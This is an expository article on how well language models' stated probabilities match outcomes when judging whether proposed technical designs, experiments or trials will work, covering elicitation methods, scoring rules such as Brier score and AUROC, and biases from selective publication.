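# Calibration of language model confidence about whether proposed technical designs will work

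## Knowing what a paper claims and predicting whether a design works

Engineers and scientists now ask language models whether a proposed experiment, algorithm, machine or component will work, and often ask for a probability too. These probabilities are useful if they match what happens when people build and test the designs, so that about 70% of the designs given a 70% chance work. This agreement is called calibration. It is harder to study for designs than for quiz questions because a model often has only a text description of a design, and the text may describe something that nobody has built.

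In a hypothetical case, a paper reports a new optimizer, the rule for adjusting a neural network's parameters (its internal numbers) during training. On a network with 130 million parameters, it matched the performance of the standard optimizer, AdamW, after half as much training text. An engineer wants to train a network with 7 billion parameters using a version of the new optimizer that she has altered to save memory. She has her company's machines for three weeks, and the run would take four with AdamW. She pastes the paper into a language model and asks whether her version will work.

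She is asking four questions at once: what the paper says, whether its finding is true, whether the finding also holds for a larger network and an altered rule, and whether the whole run will finish in three weeks, fit in the available memory, and produce a network good enough to use.

With the paper in front of it, a model can justifiably be 99% confident that the paper reports a twofold speed-up. But models sometimes misstate what papers claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, and three of the models stated the results more broadly than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases. Those models are now old, but drawing a conclusion from many papers is still hard for newer ones. In the September 2026 round of *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions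 in Health?* (2026), the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.411 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both wrong and missing facts. Summaries are most likely to leave out qualifiers such as "at 130 million parameters", which the engineer needs most.

A model can quote a paper's finding accurately and still mislead, because the finding itself may be false or exaggerated. For example, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) retested optimizers whose inventors had mostly claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. Many of the twofold figures came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Adjusting only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a network of 100 million parameters. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

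Models can catch some errors of this kind yet still be swayed by the claims that contain them. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number. One source backed its figure with an impossible statistic, such as a margin of error far too narrow for the sample. When asked to review that claim alone, nearly all the models identified the impossible margin nearly every time, though they often missed a subtler flaw in another version of the test. When asked to weigh all four sources, they gave the impossible statistics about 74% of the extra influence they gave valid ones. Telling the models exactly which checks to run did not help them distinguish between the two. Where it lowered their trust in the impossible statistics, it also lowered their trust in valid ones. A poorly tuned baseline is presumably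 harder to spot than an impossible margin, because it breaks no rule of arithmetic.

Even if the speed-up is real at 130 million parameters, it may not carry over to 7 billion. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of the best optimizers fell from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. But *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that, with the right rule for changing the settings as the network grows, a gain of about 1.4 times held from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Whether a gain carries over seems to depend on tuning details that a summary would leave out, and neither set of experiments included a network as large as 7 billion parameters.

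In *Predicting ‘It Will Work for Us’*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright treats this step as a general problem of evidence. She argues that even a perfect trial establishes only that something works somewhere. In her example, controlled trials in Tennessee showed that smaller classes raised reading scores, but when California cut its class sizes almost by half, scores barely moved. The usual explanation is that smaller classes still helped, but the state suddenly needed twice as many teachers and classrooms, and the drop in their quality cancelled the benefit. Likewise, the new optimizer could help, but the engineer's memory-saving change could cancel that benefit.

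If AdamW needs 28 days and the new optimizer takes as long per step, a twofold speed-up would cut the run to 14 days. A speed-up of 1.4 times would cut it to 20 days, which meets the deadline, and one of 1.1 times only to about 25, which is too long. However, these speed-ups measure savings in training text, not hours, and the fastest optimizers need more computation at each step. An extra 8% would stretch the 20-day run to 21.6 days and make it miss the deadline, even though the optimizer performed as well as anyone could reasonably have hoped.

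A model can be right about what a paper claims, and justifiably confident, but still be badly wrong to give a project that relies on the paper a 90% chance of success. Suppose the finding has an 80% chance of being true, a 50% chance of carrying over to the project if it is true, and an 80% chance of making the run finish on time if it carries over. The project needs all three, so its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 32%.

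Tests on real science show a similar gap between knowledge and prediction. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models could predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models knew more than 70% of the background facts that experts had listed as relevant, but their accuracy on the outcomes was between 14% and 26%. Human experts also found the questions hard, scoring about 20%. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 could pick the technical route behind a later advance from four options 79% of the time. When predicting whether a stated advance would be achieved by a given date, it was right 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss. This is a slightly different question from whether a design works, since a sound design can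 miss a date because nobody tried to build it in time.

### What "works" has to specify

A probability that a design works means little without a definition of working. Reliability engineers state such probabilities in a strict form. *Reliability*, a NASA guide by Tim Adams, defines reliability as the probability that an item performs its intended function without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions. A statement that omits any of these parts is incomplete. In one of the guide's examples, an aircraft navigation unit has a 0.9991 probability of operating as specified for the next 10 hours of flight.

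The length of the job alone can change which design is more likely to work. Adams compares two products that both last 100 hours on average. Product A fails at a constant rate, while product B's lifetimes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 hours. Over a 10-hour job, A has a 90.5% chance of surviving and B has a 98.8% chance. Over 150 hours, the same formulas give about 22% for A and about 11% for B.

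A forecast about a new design needs four things written down:

- the requirement, with a number where possible
- the operating conditions
- the time limit
- the test that decides

For the engineer, a clear statement might be that the altered optimizer will train the 7-billion-parameter network to an agreed error on held-out text within 21 days of starting, on the company's present machines, as measured at the end of the run. Decision analysts check such statements by imagining a clairvoyant who can see every future measurement but has no judgment. A statement is clear enough if the clairvoyant could say yes or no without asking anything further, which rules out "Will it work?" because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as working.

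Choosing the test takes some care, because a design can pass one reasonable test and fail another. NASA's handbook for systems engineers distinguishes verification, which shows that a product meets each written requirement, from validation, which shows that it does its job where people will use it. The trained network might reach the agreed error and still be useless to the company's customers, so a forecast that it will reach that error is not a forecast that customers will find it useful.

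The chance that a design works also depends on how many attempts are allowed. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between the chance that one particular answer from a model is correct and the share of its answers that would be correct if it tried the same question many times. If a training run crashes one time in three and crashes are independent, one attempt has a 67% chance of finishing, and three attempts have a 96% chance of producing at least one finished run.

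### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

Once "works" has a definition, forecasts can be set against results. Imagine 100 designs in two groups of 50. In the first group 35 work, and in the second 10 do. The base rate, the share of all the designs that work, is therefore 45%. Three forecasters give these probabilities before the tests:

| Forecaster | First group (35 of 50 work) | Second group (10 of 50 work) | Average forecast |
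|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 45% |
| B | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| C | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |

Forecaster A is calibrated because 70% of the designs given a 70% chance of working do work, as do 20% of those given a 20% chance. Forecaster B gives every design a 45% chance, and 45% of them work, so B is also calibrated, but B's forecasts don't help in choosing among the designs. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) makes the same point about repeated studies. If 30% of findings replicate, a constant forecast of 30% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't identify which ones will.

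B lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to designs that work than to designs that fail. C discriminates as well as A because it puts the two groups in the same order, but it is overconfident about success, with probabilities that are 32.5 percentage points too high on average.

"Overconfidence" can also describe a model's confidence in its own answers, which is easy to confuse with its confidence that a design will work. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measured overconfidence as a model's average confidence in its answers minus the share it got right. Across the paper's question sets, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, a gap of 9 points. A model can be overconfident in this sense and still be too pessimistic about designs. If it rejects ten designs with 90% confidence each time and four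 of them work, it is overconfident because only 60% of its rejections were correct, and too pessimistic because it gave each design a 10% chance of working when 40% did.

The base rate can also differ between the cases a forecaster learned from and the cases it judges. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe this in medicine, where a formula developed in hospitals with many cases of a disease tends to overstate the risk in hospitals with few. Similarly, a forecaster that learned what usually works from published successes might overstate the chance that an engineer's first drafts will work.

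One design can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If a forecaster gives a design a 70% chance of working and it fails, that doesn't show the forecaster is bad, since three in ten such designs should fail. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. Researchers can easily run that many programs but not that many engines or drug trials, so evidence on calibration will probably stay limited for the most expensive designs.

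### What a model has to go on

A language model can get knowledge of technical work in three ways. Training on text such as papers, manuals, code and discussions leaves many facts in its parameters, though coverage is uneven. A user can put documents in the prompt, as the engineer did. A model with a search tool can also look for more information.

Sehwag and colleagues turned off search so that the models could not find the published results, and varied the background notes in the prompt. Notes written by experts raised accuracy by about 3% on average but left the models' stated confidence roughly unchanged. Repeating facts that the models could already recall also helped, which suggests that models do not reliably use what they know when making predictions. Notes that the models wrote for themselves usually made their predictions worse.

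None of the three routes can supply the result of a test that nobody has run. The engineer's altered optimizer has never trained a network of that size on her data, so the model has to infer how it will behave from other people's designs. A small trial would give her some evidence, though perhaps less than she hopes. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in training, so a run stopped halfway may favour the wrong one.

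The quality of that reasoning matters because people will spend money based on it. Sehwag and colleagues give the example of protein crystallization, where the choice of conditions can lead to months of useful work or to a dead end. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes forecasts as a way to choose which published studies are worth the cost of repeating. Yang and colleagues used estimates of a model's chance of success to divide a fixed computing budget among questions.

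Calibration and discrimination affect such decisions differently. Suppose a laboratory funds every design given at least a 50% chance of working. Using A's estimates, it funds 50 designs, of which 15 fail. Using B's, it funds none. Using C's, it funds all 100, of which 55 fail, although C ranked the designs exactly as A did. Van Calster and colleagues give a real example from medicine, comparing two formulas for heart disease risk that ranked patients almost equally well. At the usual 20% threshold for treatment, the well-calibrated formula selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the one that overstated risk selected 206.

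Studies test how well language models make such forecasts by comparing the forecasts with recorded knowledge, withheld laboratory results, measured benchmark scores, reviewers' verdicts, physical limits, or the results of running or building the designs. Other experiments try to improve the models' probabilities or use them to decide what to test.

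## How a model's confidence is elicited and scored

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one, such as how likely it is, from 0% to 100%, that a proposed pump will deliver 40 litres a minute. The number in the reply is the model's stated confidence. Researchers also collect confidence as ratings or phrases, calculate it from the model's internal probabilities, or count how often the model's repeated answers agree. These methods can give different results for the same model, so a finding about calibration applies to a particular model used with a particular method.

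### Ways of obtaining confidence

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose a model must answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a proposed pump will work, and it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.54 and "No" 0.06. If we ignore all other tokens, its confidence in "Yes" is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06), or 90%.

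Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied calibration in models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, though less so when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. For open questions, the researchers had a model write an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true. The probability it assigned to "True", called P(True), helped separate right answers from wrong ones. However, models tended to rate their own answers as more plausible, which could matter when a model judges a design it has just proposed.

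Many companies do not release token probabilities, and these probabilities partly reflect which words usually follow others. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false sentence in which each word fits well after the ones before it.

Stated confidence avoids both problems. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested it on chat models trained on human feedback, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. This training tends to make token probabilities less well calibrated. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.068, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.140 for probabilities estimated from ten repeated answers. Asking for several guesses, with a probability for each, often helped further. On science questions, asking for four guesses instead of one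 reduced ChatGPT's error from 0.234 to 0.065.

Models often state their confidence in coarse numbers. Xiong and colleagues found that most lay between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters still report nearly maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong. The wording of the request also affects the number, although *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that larger models give steadier answers across wordings.

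Models can also express confidence in words such as "likely", but researchers must convert the words to numbers before scoring them, and the measured calibration depends on how they do this. Tian and colleagues tried two methods. One used a survey of what 123 people took each phrase to mean. The other used the share of answers that were right when the model chose that phrase on a separate set of questions. For ChatGPT on the science questions, the calibration error was 0.166 with the survey and 0.064 with the measured shares. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) instead spaced the phrases evenly between 0 and 1.

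Another option is to ask the model for a rating, such as 1 for no confidence and 5 for full confidence. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) described prediction tasks to four models and asked them to rate how well they would do, either from 1 to 5 or from 0.0 to 1.0. The ratings were a poor guide to how well the models did, and a worse one than the overall pattern of a model's predictions.

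Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from the agreement among its repeated answers, without asking it to state a confidence. Xiong and colleagues asked the same question several times and calculated the share of replies that matched the original answer. If the original answer is that a design will work and 18 of 20 replies match it, the confidence is 90%. They also tried weighting the replies by stated confidence. If two replies are "works" at 90% and one is "fails" at 60%, simple agreement is 67% and the weighted figure is (0.9 + 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6), or 75%. Both figures measure consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time scores 100%.

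Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can train a probe, a small formula that predicts from this activity whether the model will answer correctly. In similar early work, Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output to estimate, before the model wrote an answer, whether it knew the answer. This output did well on the kinds of question in its training data but was poorly calibrated on others. A probe trained on quiz questions might likewise give poor probabilities that pump designs will work.

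Software sometimes treats a model's reply as a verdict on a design even though nobody asked the model for its confidence. A status of "solved" may mean only that the model has filled in the form. In Yang and Wang (2026), *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, models received engineering problems and had to return several quantities with one status, "solved" or "cannot solve". Some problems described steel beams that would collapse under the given load. Claude Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 such beams, and in some of the accepted cases its reply stated that the load was beyond the limit. On a new set of designs, it again accepted some impossible ones when giving full answers, but rejected all of them when asked only whether the load or speed was feasible.

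### What later work changed

The early studies suggested that stated confidence is usually better calibrated than internal probabilities, and usually too high. Later results vary more.

The best method depends on the model. Yang and colleagues tested three open models on hard factual questions, asking each how likely it was to answer correctly. They scored the estimates by squared error, for which random numbers would get about 0.3. For gpt-oss-20b, the error was 0.19 with stated confidence and 0.60 with P(True), but for Olmo-3-7B it was 0.27 and 0.04, respectively. Probes did well for all three models and used less compute than generating a single token, though they need training examples with known results.

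Overconfidence also depends on how hard the question is. Michael and colleagues asked 11 models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was close enough. Official life tables gave the true chance. When a guess had to fall within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. But on easy science questions, almost all the models were underconfident. Models trained to reason before answering were much better calibrated on the age questions than ordinary chat models, with an average calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150.

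When models forecast outcomes in the world rather than rate their own answers, their probabilities can be too high or too low. Ren and colleagues found that a model's probabilities for a given task were often almost all too high or almost all too low, even when the model ranked the cases well. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models whether experiments would support biological hypotheses and found that the models' probabilities were too low on average.

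Newer studies also differ in when they measure confidence. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing a computer task before taking any action, and all were overconfident, by 13 to 38 percentage points on the easier of two test sets. *Last Step Matters* (2026) measured confidence during long tasks. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, compared with a success rate of 31%. By the end, confidence had fallen to 65%, which was still far too high. Forecasts made before any work begins are the most useful for deciding what to build, but they are based on the least information.

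Research on models' internals may explain such gaps. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found one internal signal related to a model's accuracy and another related to its stated confidence, and the two signals had unrelated directions. If so, a model's stated confidence may leave out useful internal information about whether its answer is right.

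### Scoring the probabilities

Suppose there are N designs, pᵢ is the probability given to design i, and yᵢ is 1 if the design works and 0 if it fails. The Brier score is the average squared error:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A perfect Brier score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 gets 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best on average by giving the probability they believe. If a design has a 70% chance of working, saying 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Saying 1 gives a worse expected score, 0.30.

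The log score, also known as cross-entropy, is proper too:

Log score = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Lower is again better, but the log score penalizes confident mistakes far more. If a design works, a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.69, one of 0.01 scores 4.6, and one of 0 scores infinity.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration alone. It sorts the forecasts into groups of similar probabilities. If group k has nₖ designs, an average forecast of fₖ and a share oₖ that work, then:

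ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |fₖ − oₖ|

The same groups can split the Brier score into parts. With o for the base rate, the split is:

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first part, reliability, penalizes poor calibration. The second, resolution, rewards separating designs that often work from designs that rarely do. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the base rate. The equation is exact if all forecasts within a group are the same.

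AUROC measures discrimination alone. It pairs every success with every failure and counts how often the success received the higher probability:

AUROC = (wins + ties/2) / (successes × failures)

Suppose four of ten designs work. Forecaster A gives every design a confidence of 0.8. Forecaster B gives 0.9 to five designs, four of which work, and 0.6 to the other five, all of which fail.

| Forecasts | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUROC |
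|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.8 for all ten | 0.40 | 1.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B: 0.9 for five, 0.6 for five | 0.265 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Base rate: 0.4 for all ten | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B's groups, with 0.8 and 0 instead | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.92 |

A's Brier score is (4 × 0.04 + 6 × 0.64) / 10, or 0.40. B's is (4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 5 × 0.36) / 10, or 0.265. B's AUROC is high because B gives the success a higher probability than the failure in 20 of the 24 success-failure pairs and the same probability in the other 4. But B's Brier score is worse than the 0.24 that comes from answering with the base rate, 0.4, every time. Compared with that 0.24, poor calibration adds 0.185 to B's score and resolution subtracts only 0.16, which gives 0.24 + 0.185 − 0.16 = 0.265.

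Someone who has seen the results can replace B's 0.9 with 0.8 and B's 0.6 with 0, which cuts the Brier score to 0.08. But this score is calculated on the same ten results used to choose the new numbers. Suppose that among the next ten designs, three of the five in B's upper group work and one of the five in the lower group does. The new numbers would then have a Brier score of 0.24, the same as always saying 0.4, and an infinite log score. A fair test of this kind of adjustment, called post-hoc recalibration, requires results that were not used to choose the numbers.

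*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes a real forecaster much like B. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, gave a probability for each, and then tried to settle them. The researchers included 87 of the conjectures in their results. The average forecast was 62%, but the model settled only 9, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always forecasting 50%, or the roughly 0.09 by always forecasting 10%. The forecasts still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could have used the forecasts to decide which conjectures to try first, but not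 to predict how many the model would settle.

### One answer or many attempts

Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same request can produce a good design on one try and a bad one on the next. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish response calibration, where confidence matches the correctness of a single answer, from capability calibration, where it matches μ, the model's success rate over many tries at the same request.

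The response version of the Brier score compares the confidence with 1 or 0 for a single answer. The capability version compares it with μ. Averaged over requests, the two are related by:

capability score = expected response score − average of μ(1 − μ)

Suppose a model produces a working circuit on 70% of tries and gives 0.7 as its confidence before each one. Its average squared error (Brier score) is 0.21 if each confidence is compared with whether that circuit works, but a perfect 0 if it is compared with the model's success rate. The difference, 0.7 × 0.3, comes entirely from the randomness of the model's answers.

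Even knowing for certain whether one answer is right can be a poor basis for predicting whether a model will succeed over many attempts, because one wrong answer is weak evidence about later ones. Yang and colleagues tried to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem at least once in 64 attempts. For Qwen3-8B, predictions based on whether one particular answer was right had an average squared error of 0.154, compared with 0.013 for predictions based on a probe's imperfect estimate of the success rate.

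*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found that rewarding a model for accurate confidence taught it earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which of its attempts at a task would fail. Learning to predict these two kinds of failure may require different information.

Measuring μ requires many results for each request. Yang and colleagues used 100 answers per question, which gives a standard error of 5 percentage points when the true rate is 50%. A study that builds one machine per request can score only that machine. The machine may also work on some days and not others, so even a perfect judge of a finished design might not be able to give a probability of 0 or 1.

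### What each form of question can show

The probability that a particular design will work is the most informative kind of answer a model can give. Researchers can use these probabilities to measure both calibration and discrimination if they have enough designs, and a user can apply any threshold that suits the costs and gains. For example, if building a design that fails loses $1 million and building one that works gains $4 million, it is profitable on average to build any design with more than a 20% chance of working.

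Some studies have a model choose between two designs. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of machine learning ideas from public leaderboards. The correct answer for each pair is the idea that scored higher on a given benchmark. A model could choose correctly every time and still be unable to predict whether either idea improves on existing methods. If one design has a 6% chance of working and another 3%, the first is the right choice but will probably fail. This format is enough for someone who has already decided to test one of the two designs, but not for someone who might test neither.

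Accuracy on such choices also depends on how different the designs are. Mule and colleagues sorted their pairs by the gap in scores, and more than half fell into the group with the smallest gaps. A test with larger gaps would presumably be easier. AUROC is also a kind of accuracy on pairs, but each of its pairs contains one design that worked and one that failed, whereas both designs in a leaderboard pair may have worked or both may have failed.

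An ordinal rating, such as 4 out of 5, ranks designs without giving the probability that any of them will work. A study can therefore check only whether designs rated 4 work more often than designs rated 3, or whether answers with higher ratings are more often correct, as *SciPredict* did with its models' confidence ratings. AUROC can summarize such an ordering, but the Brier score and ECE require a probability for each rating. Treating 4 out of 5 as 80% is an assumption. The measured success rate of items rated 4 is a better estimate, but it comes from the data rather than the model.

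An accept-or-reject answer is even harder to interpret, because a model that accepts a design might give it a 51% or a 99% chance of working. Scoring such answers requires both the false approval rate, which is the share of bad designs the model accepts, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of good designs it rejects. The first rate isn't enough because a model that rejects everything never makes a false approval. In the main test by Yang and Wang, GPT-6-Luna rejected 19 of 20 impossible beams but also flagged 18 of 38 possible beams and disks as faulty. GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 20 and flagged none of the 38.

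### Small samples, groups, base rates and leaked results

Results from a few dozen designs are imprecise. For the conjectures, the 95% interval around the 10% success rate runs from 5.5% to 18.5%. Only one conjecture had a forecast of 90% or more, so the model's failure to settle it is almost no evidence about the accuracy of forecasts that high. The outcomes were also not fully independent, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. Khaitan and colleagues had no forecasts below 50%, because the model kept only problems it rated itself likely to solve.

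Small samples also make calibration look worse than it is. Suppose a forecaster gives ten designs a 50% chance each, and each independently has a 50% chance of working. The probability that exactly five work is only about 25%. The ECE counts chance deviations in either direction as error, so its expected value is about 0.12 even though the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

ECE also depends on how the forecasts are grouped. For example, a forecaster might give 0.61 to ten designs, all of which work, and 0.69 to ten others, three of which work. If one group covers everything from 0.6 to 0.7, the average forecast is 0.65 and 13 of the 20 designs (65%) work, so the ECE is 0. If the groups are half as wide, the two sets of forecasts are separated and the ECE is 0.39. Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of forecasts in each of ten groups, while Michael and colleagues used ten ranges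 of equal width and a separate group for forecasts of exactly 1. ECE figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

A smooth calibration error avoids fixed groups. Igoe and colleagues estimated the success rate at each probability p as a weighted average of all the outcomes, in which designs with forecasts close to p count most:

r(p) = Σ K(p, pⱼ) yⱼ / Σ K(p, pⱼ)

smooth calibration error = (1/N) Σ |r(pᵢ) − pᵢ|

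K is a bell-shaped weight that shrinks as pⱼ gets further from p, with a correction near 0 and 1. The analyst still has to choose the bell's width. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a related version that smooths the errors, yᵢ − pᵢ, instead of the outcomes and sets the width automatically. Smoothing does not remove the upward bias in small samples.

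A change in the base rate can greatly harm calibration. Igoe and colleagues made half of their hypotheses true, although only about 9% of the measurements in one of their sources showed a significant effect. Suppose a model is calibrated on a set where half the designs work, and then judges a set where 9% do. If the evidence is as informative as before, only about 19% of the designs it rates at 70% will work, though its AUROC may not change. The Brier score also needs a new benchmark, because always stating the base rate scores 0.25 in the first set and 0.08 in the second, so a score of 0.15 is better than the benchmark in the first set but worse in the second.

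A test does not measure forecasting if the model can find or remember the result. Khaitan and colleagues removed eight conjectures that had been solved before the model gave its probabilities, including five that the model had wrongly listed as open. Mule and colleagues deleted leftover statements about performance from the idea descriptions in their test set, and built a second test from papers published in 2024 or later, which a model was less likely to have seen in training. Igoe and colleagues found that 53% of the genetic results in their test set also appeared in the training data, as evidence for other hypotheses, but removing these cases barely changed the scores.

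A question can also reveal its answer without containing the result. In 30 pairs of problems from an earlier study by Yang and Wang, the stated load or speed alone separated possible from impossible designs with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00, so a model could have done well without using any mechanics. In their new problems, the same shortcut gives an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.57, close to guessing.

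## Why learning from the literature could distort confidence in a design

Language models learn about technical designs mainly from text that people chose to write and publish. Researchers have proposed several reasons why this text, or later training, could distort a model's confidence that a design will work. Experiments have only partly tested most of these proposals.

### Selective publication

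Suppose 100 laboratories each try a new kind of battery, and 20 succeed. If a success has an 80% chance of being published and a failure has a 10% chance, the literature will contain about 16 successes and 8 failures. A reader who ignores this selection will estimate a success rate of 67% (16 of 24), when the true rate is 20%.

The size of the error is easiest to see with odds, the ratio of successes to failures:

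published odds = true odds × (publication rate of successes / publication rate of failures)

A true success rate of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. Successes are eight times as likely as failures to appear in print, so the published odds are 2, or a success rate of 67%. With the same factor of eight, a true rate of 2% would look like 14%, and one of 60% would look like 92%.

There is good evidence that the selection is strong in some fields. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison in psychology between ordinary papers and Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the result. Of 152 ordinary papers, 96% reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Some of this gap may exist because researchers use Registered Reports for riskier ideas.

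Selection also exaggerates the size of published effects. A small study of a weak effect reaches statistical significance only when chance makes the effect look large. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation of studies that had a 6% chance of detecting a real effect. The significant results overstated the effect by an average factor of 9.7, and 24% of them got its direction wrong. Such an exaggeration could lead an engineer to believe that a new battery will store the 30% more energy it needs to be worth building, when the real improvement is smaller.

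Every published report in the battery example is accurate, but real papers also contain false findings, which add a second error. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true. For psychology, Chauhan puts the first share at 92% and estimates the second at 36%, the proportion of 100 studies that other researchers managed to replicate, which gives a gap of 56 percentage points. This estimate is rough, and Chauhan expects smaller gaps in fields with stricter testing, such as parts of engineering. A search tool could make the problem worse, because a query phrased as a hypothesis tends to match supporting abstracts more closely than reports of failure.

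None of this shows that language models inherit the bias. Lee proposes a test but has not run it. It would take 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, give models only the information available when each trial began, and ask for the probability of success. Lee expects models to give high probabilities to trials that failed. That alone would not show a bias, because a calibrated forecaster who cannot tell the trials apart gives them all the same probability. The average forecast would also have to exceed the share of trials that succeeded.

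Even then, the excess could have another cause, so Lee also suggests comparing medical fields. If selective publication is the cause, models should be most wrong in the fields where the published success rate is furthest above the real one.

### Forecasts of clinical trials

Older language models have predicted that nearly all clinical trials would succeed. *Can artificial intelligence predict clinical trial outcomes?* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 correctly predicted 99.8% of the successes but only 0.8% of the failures. Llama 3 predicted 9% of the failures. HINT, a specialized model for trial data, predicted 47% of them but missed 42% of the successes.

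Newer models recognize many more failures. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on trials whose results became public only after a cutoff date, and used automated searches to remove any trial with earlier results. On questions about whether a treatment would do significantly better than the comparison, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 71% on the first set of trials and 74% on the second. Balanced accuracy averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a model gets right, so predicting success every time scores 50%. To reach 71%, GPT-5 must have recognized at least 42% of the failures. But a logistic regression scored 73% on the second set, so GPT-5 was not clearly better than much simpler methods.

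Wang and colleagues also found in early experiments that adding results from animal and observational studies to the prompt consistently made the predictions worse. Adding the results of about 15 similar completed trials usually helped a little, although not on every type of question. Selective publication could explain this difference, but it could also arise because animal studies are less relevant to patients.

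Drug developers have noticed the same problem. Fierce Biotech's *With fine-tuned AI models, OpenAI, Babylon aim to predict clinical trial successes* quotes Sacha Schermerhorn, the head of the drug company Babylon, as saying that a model that starts from published studies will be "overly sanguine" because "every molecule ever published has cured some rodent model". Babylon and OpenAI fine-tuned the model o3-mini on scientific literature and findings from 430 trials, and its AUROC on a separate set of studies rose from 0.65 to 0.84. AUROC measures how well the model ranks trials, so this improvement does not show whether its probabilities were still too high.

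The other two studies don't answer this question either. Testing Lee's hypothesis requires comparing the average predicted probability with the success rate. Jin and colleagues scored only predictions of success or failure. Wang and colleagues asked for probabilities, but in their main results they scored only whether the most probable answer was right.

### Details that papers leave out

Even if laboratories published every result, their papers would omit much of what a builder needs to know. A paper might report a battery electrode's composition but not how evenly the coating must be spread, how far each dimension can vary, or which settings failed. Lee argues that researchers learn such things from their own failures and pass them on through mentoring and conversation.

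Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, express the loss mathematically. Suppose a question has m possible answers and a description leaves η bits of uncertainty about which is right. Any model that relies on the description alone then has an error rate of at least:

P(error) ≥ (η − 1) / log₂(m − 1)

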